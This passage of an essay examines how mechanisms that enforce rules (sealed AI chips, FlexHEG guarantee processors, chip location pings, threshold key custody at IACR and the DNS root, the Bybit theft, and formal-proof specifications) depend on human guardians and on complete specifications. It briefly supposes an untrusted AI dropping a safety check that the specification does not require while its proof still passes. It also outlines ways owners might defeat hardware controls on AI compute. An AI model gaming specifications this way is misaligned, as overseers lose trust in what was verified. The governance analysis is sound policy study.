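The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries about hackers, because the cloud company also wants to keep them out. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might still reach the hardware if they had the opportunity, such as rogue technicians, someone who tampers with a delivery, or a government that compels access.

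A chip meant to stop its owner from training a forbidden AI model is held by the person with a reason to break it. The owner can work on it in private for as long as necessary and buy spares to practise on. Electricity suppliers have the same problem with meters, so they seal them and send someone to inspect them.

Claims about such hardware often blur several properties. A *tamper-proof* device would be impossible to alter, but no real device meets that standard. A *tamper-resistant* device makes alteration slow and expensive. A *tamper-evident* one, like the meter, may be easy to open but shows that somebody has opened it. The evidence has no effect unless an inspector comes, recognises the damage and reports it. Some devices are also *tamper-responsive*, meaning that sensors detect an intrusion and trigger a reaction, such as erasing the keys.

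Inspection is more likely to catch an owner who has to tamper with many devices. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed AI chips and the owner has opened 500 of them. An inspector who examines 60 at random has a little under a 5 percent chance (about 0.95⁶⁰) of missing all the opened ones. If the owner has opened only one chip, the chance of missing it is more than 99 percent. Seals therefore suit rules that an owner would need many chips to break, such as a limit on very large training runs. They are poor protection for an attestation key, because one stolen key may be enough to forge reports for any number of machines.

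The calculation also assumes that an opened seal always looks opened. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people can apparently defeat, and recommend adding cameras and other layers of protection.

### Putting the rule on the AI chip

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA. They reason that rival states might agree to limit dangerous AI development if each could verify that the others were complying. But there may be no inspector whom all of them would allow to see their secrets, so the chip would take the inspector's place.

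Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler *guarantee processor* between it and the outside world. This processor could see the data and instructions going in and out, and sign limited claims about them. It might certify that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking a training run above a threshold unless several governments had approved it. The owner would have to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the signing key and could destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

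This goes further than attestation with existing TEEs. As Petrie and Aarne explain, a TEE can help show what software a developer ran, but the developer can still run other software without guarantees. A guarantee processor that controls the only path into the chip could block that software.

The proposal depends on some demanding assumptions:

- The design and code of the guarantee processor are open, so that every party can look for back doors.
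- The physical chips match the published design.
- The enclosure withstands attack by a determined state.
- All the relevant states are satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain.
- Nobody can assemble enough powerful chips without the device.

An open design is the easiest of these to arrange. To check that the chips match it, Petrie and Aarne suggest picking some at random and comparing scans of them with the published plans. This has the same advantage as Wheeler's compiler test, because a saboteur in the factory has to act before knowing which chips the inspectors will choose. Another option is to put processors from three manufacturers in each device and use the majority result. This creates a new opening for sabotage, since one bad processor might be able to interfere with the chip.

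The enclosure is the weakest point. Petrie and colleagues want one that resists "even highly-motivated nation states", yet Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. When they wrote, only four products held the top rating in the main American certification scheme for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security modules these products protect, because one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through an enclosure meant to keep tools out.

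Time is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices in large-scale use by 2027, before a wave of data-centre construction. They also estimated that a version built into the chip would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier after a manufacturer started work. Even if work had started in April 2025, that would have happened at the end of 2028 at best. Parts added to finished chips could arrive sooner, but an owner could remove them more easily.

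In 2025 an early prototype measured a chip's power use from outside, which is far short of controlling the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described FlexHEG as conceptual and recommended pursuing simpler mechanisms in parallel. One is a licence that a chip needs to keep working. Another would restrict which other chips it can work with, so nobody could join thousands of chips into a larger machine.

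### A law about where chips are

American lawmakers have focused on the narrower question of whether exported AI chips are where their buyers said they would be. By one estimate, more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who worked with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to compare five ways of checking a chip's location. Only physical inspections and a method based on pings met all their criteria, which included security and accuracy. Pings were more cost-effective but have serious limitations.

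A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and whatever answered is within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so no check in the field is harder to corrupt. However, it locates the key that signed the reply. If somebody copied that key to a computer in an approved country, the computer could answer for a chip somewhere else.

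The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, attestations by people at the companies, and pings. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls that Nvidia's own representatives were much more relaxed in private, though they put nothing in writing.

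Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is about inspection rather than law, and it seems right.

Lawmakers have been trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. In July, China denounced the planned chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip-export bills for inclusion in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

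### The factory at the end of the chain

Premise 5 is that nobody can alter, capture or disable the mechanism. No chip now on sale meets that standard against an owner with a state's resources. A weaker, more plausible premise is that breaking enough devices would cost more than it gained, or that somebody would probably notice. That may be enough for domestic regulation, where Petrie and Aarne think a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the hardware. The weaker premise is much less reliable between rival states, and a state that can make its own chips can leave the arrangement by omitting the device.

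The weaker version also depends on the people who make the chip, certify its key, and inspect the seals. One dishonest employee at the chip factory can copy the keys and undo the work of all the honest ones, whereas the ceremonies that produce cryptographic values protect everyone as long as one participant is honest. Petrie and Aarne see a similar danger in designs that disable a tampered chip by destroying its access to essential firmware, since a single leak from the manufacturer could revive every such chip.

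Petrie and colleagues would answer this with more watching. Rival governments would monitor the chip factories, keep a register of powerful chips and take samples apart, while whistleblowers and spies looked for what the inspectors missed. That could work, and it might reveal far fewer secrets than inspecting the AI companies directly. But it relies on the rivals' suspicion of one another, much like Hurwicz's three guards in a circle.

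## Who holds the keys

A copied key can do great damage outside chip factories too. A software company signs its updates with a secret key, and a blockchain validator votes with one. Anyone who copies the key can act in the owner's name, and an owner who loses it can no longer act at all. Spare copies protect against loss but make theft easier. *Key custody*, the arrangement that determines who can use, replace or lose a key, has to address both risks.

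### Splitting a secret

In an old textbook puzzle, eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses a curve instead of padlocks. Its *threshold scheme* divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

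The scheme works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. The secret *s* is the constant term:

*q*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Whoever sets up the scheme picks the other coefficients at random and gives the first person *q*(1), the second *q*(2), and so on. Any *k* people can work out the polynomial from their points and compute its value at zero, which is *s*.

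Suppose the secret is 7, any two of three trustees should be able to recover it, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. Two points determine a line, so the dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses *q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. Ada receives *q*(1) = 10, Ben receives *q*(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and Cleo receives *q*(3) = 16, which is 5. If Ada and Cleo meet, they can compare their shares, which go from 10 to 5 in two steps. That is a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, so each step adds 3. Subtracting 3 from Ada's 10 gives *q*(0) = 7, the secret.

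Ada learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. A secret of 0 would fit her share if the slope were 10, a secret of 1 would fit if it were 9, and each of the other possible secrets also fits with exactly one slope, so more computing power would not help her.

The trustees can also replace their shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 5, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. If a thief copied Ada's old share, 10, and later steals Ben's new share, 6, the line through them gives 3, which is wrong. If the trustees replace their shares regularly, a thief must therefore steal enough shares between one change and the next to recover the secret.

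The simple scheme is vulnerable when the dealer splits the secret and again when the trustees combine their shares, because at both points the whole secret exists in one place. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. Someone who had tampered with the machine could keep a copy of the key. More recent methods let each trustee compute part of a signature on their own device, so nobody assembles the key. The trustees can also create the key jointly, much as participants in a ceremony create the setup values for some commitments.

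### Loss against collusion

A higher threshold makes a key harder to steal and easier to lose. Suppose each trustee loses their share with probability 0.02, and an attacker manages to corrupt each one with probability 0.05. If all three shares are necessary, one loss is enough to make the key unusable, and the attacker needs everybody:

- Loss: 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588
- Corruption: 0.05³ = 0.000125

If any two shares are enough, it takes two losses to make the key unusable, but the attacker needs only two people:

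- Loss: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.00118
- Corruption: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

| Shares needed | Chance that the key becomes unusable | Chance that an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Requiring two of three keyholders instead of all three makes loss about 50 times less likely and corruption 58 times more likely. Adding people can reduce both risks, as three of five does compared with two of three. But somebody then has to find two more trustworthy people and keep in touch with them.

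These figures assume that the trustees fail independently, which may not be true if they work for the same employer, keep their shares in the same building or use the same software. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a single event, such as a court order or a flaw in that software, gives an attacker all three shares. Under the three-of-three rule, the attacker's chance then rises from 0.0125 percent to just over 1 percent, about 80 times as high. A threshold also specifies a number of shares, not a number of people. Shamir suggests giving a company's president three shares, so that the president can sign cheques alone. That may suit a company, but an outsider told only that a signature takes three shares could easily assume that it takes three people.

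### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, encountered this trade-off in its own election. It used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. The three members of the election committee each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two members could collude to read the votes. On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that nobody could decrypt the result because one member had irretrievably lost their part, which it called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

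The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same voters and candidates. It adopted a two-of-three rule for the keys and promised the trustees a clear written procedure. Moti Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. As heise online's *WTF* observes, these cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

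There was a case for requiring all three trustees to take part in the count. An election is easier to rerun than most things people protect with keys are to replace, and a lost result does less harm than a secretly altered one. The public election page also showed that two trustees had supplied their parts and one had not, so outsiders could confirm what had gone wrong. But a unanimity rule gives every trustee a veto. In some other election, a trustee who disliked the likely result could pretend to have lost a key, and nobody could prove otherwise. If any two of the three trustees could complete the count, it would take two people to block it.

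### The root key of the internet's address system

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures to its answers so that computers can detect forgeries. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, in a chain that begins with one root key. The public half of that key is built into much of the software that checks the signatures.

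The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the secret half of the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, runs IANA. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony in which they use the root key to sign the working keys that will protect the root for the next three months.

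IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. No officer may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a key that unlocks the backups, and five of these volunteers are needed for recovery. Each volunteer must prove every year that they still have their share, so IANA should discover a loss before it needs the backups.

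The policy also sets the PIN for every smartcard at 11223344. The PIN resembles the launch code of eight zeros, but IANA publishes it and doesn't depend on its secrecy. The protection comes from the locked room, the people watching, and the deposit boxes that hold the officers' cards. An officer takes home only the metal key to a box, while the cards stay in IANA's facility. A locksmith could drill the locks on the boxes.

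In February 2020, the ceremony had to wait because the lock on a safe would not open, according to The Register (2020). Slides by IANA (2020) show that the delay lasted four days and that staff worried about finishing before the volunteers had to fly home. By April, the pandemic had made it hard for the volunteers to travel. Assembling three of them was difficult because IANA had spread them around the world to make collusion harder.

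ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four plans, in order of preference:

- Hold the ceremony in Virginia as usual.
- Use only the three officers for that site who lived in the United States, with nobody in reserve.
- Hold it in California with local staff and no outside volunteers in the room.
- Stop signing the root and ask operators everywhere to switch off DNSSEC checks.

Without new signatures, DNSSEC would have stopped working in July, along with many internet names. IANA considered drilling open the deposit boxes. After IANA presented its options on a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected there that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

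ICANN chose the third plan, without the drill. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the volunteers' secure items went separately to different staff members near Los Angeles. Seven people carried out the ceremony, the volunteers took part by video, and anyone could watch online. The group made nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody had to meet again that year.

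This was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but it showed how much the three-of-seven rule depends on the operator's cooperation. According to the minutes, ICANN had expressly designed the sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster. The rule therefore cannot physically prevent determined staff from using the key, but it makes doing so conspicuous, because they would have to break into boxes or obtain the volunteers' keys, and explain the volunteers' absence.

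This makes publicity more important. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script with handwritten-style annotations of what happened, footage from three audit cameras, the signing computer's logs and a copy of its operating system. An outsider can compare these records and look for an unexplained signature. The footage would not reveal whether someone had secretly copied the key years earlier.

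### Honest signers, false screen

Trustees can also fail together while honestly doing their job. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program released funds only if several authorised people signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

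The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website's code. Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The transaction they actually signed replaced the program controlling the wallet, and the attackers then emptied the wallet. They did not have to steal the signers' keys or bribe anyone, and the blockchain correctly accepted the signatures.

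In the calculation for three trustees, each additional signer makes corruption less likely. Here one altered website deceived all the signers at once, so another signer using the same site would have added little protection. It would be safer for each signer to decode the transaction with different software on a separate computer and compare the result with what the signing device is about to approve. Independent proof checkers are useful for the same reason, but here people have to do the comparing, and they may stop reading closely after a hundred routine transfers.

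### Whoever signs the update can change the rule

Bybit's signers had unknowingly approved an update to the program that required their signatures for every withdrawal, and the new version removed that protection. Whoever holds the *update key* that signs new versions of a proof checker or a chip can likewise change the rule that the old version enforced. If an AI chip needs an update every three months, as the FlexHEG proposal suggests, the holder of that key could raise the limit on training runs, exempt one company from it, or let every chip stop working.

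There are three basic ways to limit this power, and designers often combine them.

| Design | Who can change the rule | What happens when somebody finds a bug | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Nobody | It stays until users move to another program | Attackers can exploit it indefinitely |
| Delayed update | The key holder, after a public wait | It stays open during the wait | Nobody notices a bad update in time, or nobody can cancel it |
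| Threshold approval | Any *k* of *n* signers | They can repair it at once if enough of them respond | *k* signers are corrupt or deceived together |

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture is a good argument against fixed code, the purest version of a guardian that nobody can capture. If nobody could have changed Lean's checker, it would have gone on accepting the disproof. With a compulsory 30-day wait for changes, everyone could have read about the bug for a month before the repair took effect. Letting someone skip the wait in an emergency solves that problem but gives that person the power the wait was meant to limit.

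The root of the DNS combines threshold approval with a delay. IANA's new root key first appeared on 11 January 2025, signed by the old one. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the servers that look up names for users can add a new key to their trusted list after observing and validating it for 30 days. If thieves had stolen the old key and announced their own successor, IANA would have had a month to notice. ICANN reports that more than 95 percent of the servers that send in data adopted the new key.

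In the August 2026 ceremony, the group prepared signatures both for switching to the new key and for reverting to the old one. The switch took place on 11 October. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese registry JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement that it had gone as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems. IANA intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Bybit's wallet had no comparable waiting period. Even a day's delay before the new program took control might have given the exchange time to discover the fraud.

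A delay doesn't filter out bad updates, so somebody has to inspect them. For software, proof-carrying code offers some help, because a device could reject any new checker that arrives without a proof that it meets the old specification. The update key would then be much less dangerous, since its holder could repair or speed up the checker but not weaken its guarantees. Whoever holds the key that changes the specification would still have the original power.

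### Who appoints the trustees

An obvious objection to all these arrangements is that trustees are agents, so a mechanism that depends on their keys brings back the regress along with the guardians it was meant to replace.

The new guardians are nonetheless in a better position than the warehouse guard and the supervisor who shared the bribe. The worker needed only the people directly above to keep quiet. The new system can still fail, but an attacker who wants to use a three-of-seven key has to win over three people, and anyone approached may report the attempt. If each would report it with probability one in five, the chance that three all keep quiet is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, even if all three would otherwise accept. Public ceremonies add to the attacker's risk, because the attacker also has to deceive the people watching.

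This reply works only if the trustees are independent of one another, and whoever appoints them has much control over that. In the cryptographers' election, the association's president set up the committee whose members later held the keys, according to its June board minutes (IACR, 2025). For the DNS root, IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* has the operator choose from volunteers. The operator looks for integrity, sound judgment and geographic diversity, among other things, and does not disclose its discussions of candidates. It may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year.

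This power has some limits. The operator retires at most one long-serving officer at each regular ceremony, which would slow an attempt to fill a site with friends, though resignations can speed it up. IANA's page *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the names, countries and roles of the people it has chosen, so outsiders can object to them. Nothing in the published record suggests that IANA has chosen badly. But an appointer who wanted compliant trustees could choose them from the start instead of having to corrupt three of seven strangers.

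Rival organisations could share the appointments instead. If three organisations each chose two trustees, and any four of the six trustees could use the key, no organisation's appointees could use it or block its use on their own. Two organisations could still combine against the third, and somebody would have to choose the three organisations. At the DNS root, ICANN can change even the thresholds internally, because its own committee approves amendments to the key policy.

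## Who decides what is to be proved

A well-guarded update key protects a specification from later changes, but somebody has to write the specification first. A proof checker cannot help with that, because its result would be the same even if the specification were useless or the theorem were the wrong one to prove.

A specification can fail people in three ways. It may omit something they need, it may not mean what its author intended, or it may match the author's intent but rest on values that the people who have to live with it reject. Testing and careful reading can expose omissions and misstatements, but a disagreement about values can remain even after everyone has read the whole specification.

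### What the proof leaves out

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that it works. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes giving Claude the code without the theorems and documentation, in case knowing it had been verified made Claude give up early. Claude then *fuzzed* the program, running it on vast numbers of strange or damaged inputs to try to break it.

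In more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program runs on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. For a 156-byte file with that number as its stated data size, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of that space. The bug was in the trusted base, and a better theorem about compression would not have prevented it.

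The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It took the size of the contents from the file's header without checking it, so a tiny file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program compares the claimed size with the real file first. The theorem about getting the original back doesn't apply here, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, and an attacker sends something else. That theorem alone doesn't even require compression, since a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it.

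Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep the same data on several machines and come with machine-checked proofs, and found 16.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
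| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tools pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | One check could never fail, because it tested something already known to be true |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

The zero is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and even mature unverified systems have many bugs in them.

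The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, so a counter that is sent one request to add one might add two. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned off the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap. They had promised *linearizability*, which roughly means that several machines behave like one machine handling requests one at a time, and in their view this did not include discarding duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make that clear.

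IronFleet's users were safe because its programmers had done more than the specification demanded. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme gives up that protection because it leaves the programmer outside the trusted base. An untrusted AI rewarded for speed might well drop the duplicate check, and its proof would still pass. A trusted programmer's common sense fills many of the gaps in a specification, but without it people have to write down everything they care about.

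Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that looks for gaps in a specification by disabling conditions and statements in the code, then checking whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. But this method can find a missing requirement only if the code already meets it. It would not have found lean-zip's missing size check, because there was no check to disable.

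### A theorem that means something else

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it covers Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because someone can prove it and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

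Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis came close to a subtler error. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. Zeta has no value at 1, where its formula would divide by zero. But a Lean function has to return something for every input, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's zeta has an arbitrary value at 1.

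The first formal statement did not exclude the point 1 (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the arbitrary value there had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real one. The value is about −0.977, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, so the first version happened to be equivalent to the correct one. Nobody could have learned this from the statement alone, because it depends on a definition elsewhere in the library.

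Notation can mislead readers too. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the whole numbers or the operations on them, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Names can also mislead, since anyone can call a statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`. For doubtful cases, Lean's manual points to external checkers that can print a statement in a raw form unaffected by changes to the notation.

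Sometimes the formal statement is faithful to the original, but the original is flawed. In November 2025, the company Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, proved a version of problem 124 from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, announced the proof to other Lean users, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until the AI found the easy solution.

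### Reading the statement of a 17-million-line proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and people became confident in it without reading most of them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked the statement. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Volunteers put it in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records matches for all five of the release's main theorems, which also cover relatives of the zeta function.

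Artificial Wasteland counts nineteen lines a person has to read, or twenty-four with the list of axioms, and tests them by removing one clause at a time. Removing the clause that excludes negative even numbers, for instance, makes −2 a counterexample.

These few lines depend on lower-level definitions in Mathlib, which can change. Five days later, another Anthropic researcher released a shorter version of the proof that uses a different version of the library. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower ones were not, and said that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. There is no particular reason to suspect that they aren't, but identical lines of Lean can have different meanings if they depend on different libraries.

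Other famous theorems and conjectures take much longer to state formally. Xena reports that stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. In the company Axiom's AI-written proof of the classification, the definitions that matter run to about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the unusual groups.

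The author thinks the best evidence for that statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is stronger evidence than it sounds, because if a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a proof could still exist if a definition covered too much. At the extreme, a list that accidentally included every group would make the theorem trivial.

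Readers also have to check that the formal theorem is the one in the accompanying paper. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

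### From a request to a specification

Most people who want software describe it in a sentence or two and have an AI write the code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri proposes using AI to turn such requests into specifications that a machine can check. The main obstacle is that only the user can tell whether the specification is right.

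Examples make the user's job easier. Suppose a program should find the elements that two lists share, and the user confirms that for 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 the answer is 2, 3. A good specification should accept that answer and reject altered ones. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions: everything in the result must appear in both lists, and nothing may appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but an automated test found that it also accepts an empty list in place of 2, 3, because an empty list contains nothing that could break either condition. Requiring the result to include everything the two lists share fixes this.

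To find out what a user wants, a system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. For larger systems it can be unclear what to ask, and Lahiri wonders what a condition on the output would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

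TiCoder's questions also go to whoever ordered the program. If an insurer orders software to sort claims, the insurer answers the questions and the claimants never see them. The claimants may then have good reason to object even if the software does exactly what the insurer intended.

### A power grid and the number ε

Suppose a country will let an AI control its power grid only with a proof that the probability of the controller causing harm is less than some small number ε. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), which sets out the thesis of a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI at Britain's ARIA, describes something close to this. It gives grid control as an example and suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Although the country's requirement includes a numerical limit, somebody has to make at least five choices before anyone can prove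 that the controller meets it.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| What counts as harm | A blackout, damaged equipment, higher bills, pollution |
| To whom | Anybody at all, the average customer, each customer separately |
| Over what period | An hour, a year, the controller's whole working life |
| Compared with what | The present human operators, a grid that nobody adjusts, the best controller available |
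| How large ε is | One in a hundred, one in a million |

Whether a controller passes can depend on whom the rule protects. Imagine a grid with a million customers, where a shortage once a year forces the controller to cut off 10,000 of them. One controller picks them at random, so each customer has a 1 percent chance of losing power that year. Another always cuts off the same district, so people there are certain to lose power and everyone else is safe. Let ε be 2 percent a year. If the rule protects the average customer, both controllers pass, because the average risk is 1 percent. If it protects each customer separately, only the random one passes. If harm means an outage anywhere, both fail.

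The period a probability covers matters just as much. If the chance of a blackout is one in a million in each hour, independently, the chance of at least one blackout is about 0.9 percent over a year and 23 percent over thirty years.

"Doing nothing" is ambiguous too. Suppose the chance of a major blackout next year is 4 percent with the AI, 3 percent with the present operators, and 90 percent if nobody adjusts the grid. The AI prevents a great deal of harm if "doing nothing" means leaving the grid unattended, but if it means keeping the present operators, the AI adds one percentage point of risk and fails for any ε below that.

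Choosing a tiny ε doesn't avoid the problem, because safety costs money. A stricter limit might mean keeping another power station on standby. Customers would pay for it, and people living nearby would breathe its fumes. The probability comes from a model of the grid, which may be wrong, but even a perfect model would leave all five choices open.

### Adding up what people want

Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would then spend their effort on those parts, using tools that point out hidden assumptions and strange cases. The programme also aims for specifications close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams that study the social side. Among them, Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick works on combining people's safety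 preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that come out of public deliberation.

Some disagreements are easier to settle than others. If people differ only about the size of ε, and each prefers values closer to their own, then the middle value wins a majority vote against any other. There may be no such winner when they disagree about what harm is. Suppose three equally large groups rank three possible aims for the grid:

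| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | Fewest blackouts | Equal sharing of cuts | Lowest bills |
| The district that usually loses power | Equal sharing of cuts | Lowest bills | Fewest blackouts |
| Factory owners | Lowest bills | Fewest blackouts | Equal sharing of cuts |

Two of the three groups prefer fewest blackouts to equal sharing, two prefer equal sharing to lowest bills, and two prefer lowest bills to fewest blackouts. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the groups vote on two aims and then vote between the winner and the third, the aim introduced last will win, so the person who sets the order of the votes chooses the specification.

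Bargaining methods that take into account how strongly people feel can break the cycle, and they are of interest in Ammann's programme. But they also give people a reason to exaggerate, which is a central kind of problem in Hurwicz's field.

### How far openness can help

A supporter of mechanical enforcement can answer that human guards also make value judgments, but privately and case by case, and the public finds out afterwards, if at all. A specification is usually much shorter than the program it governs. People can read it before it takes effect, try it on examples, and object while it can still be changed. Some specifications hardly need debate. Memory safety, the rule that a program may access only the memory it is entitled to use, suits authors, users and competitors, and hurts almost no one but attackers.

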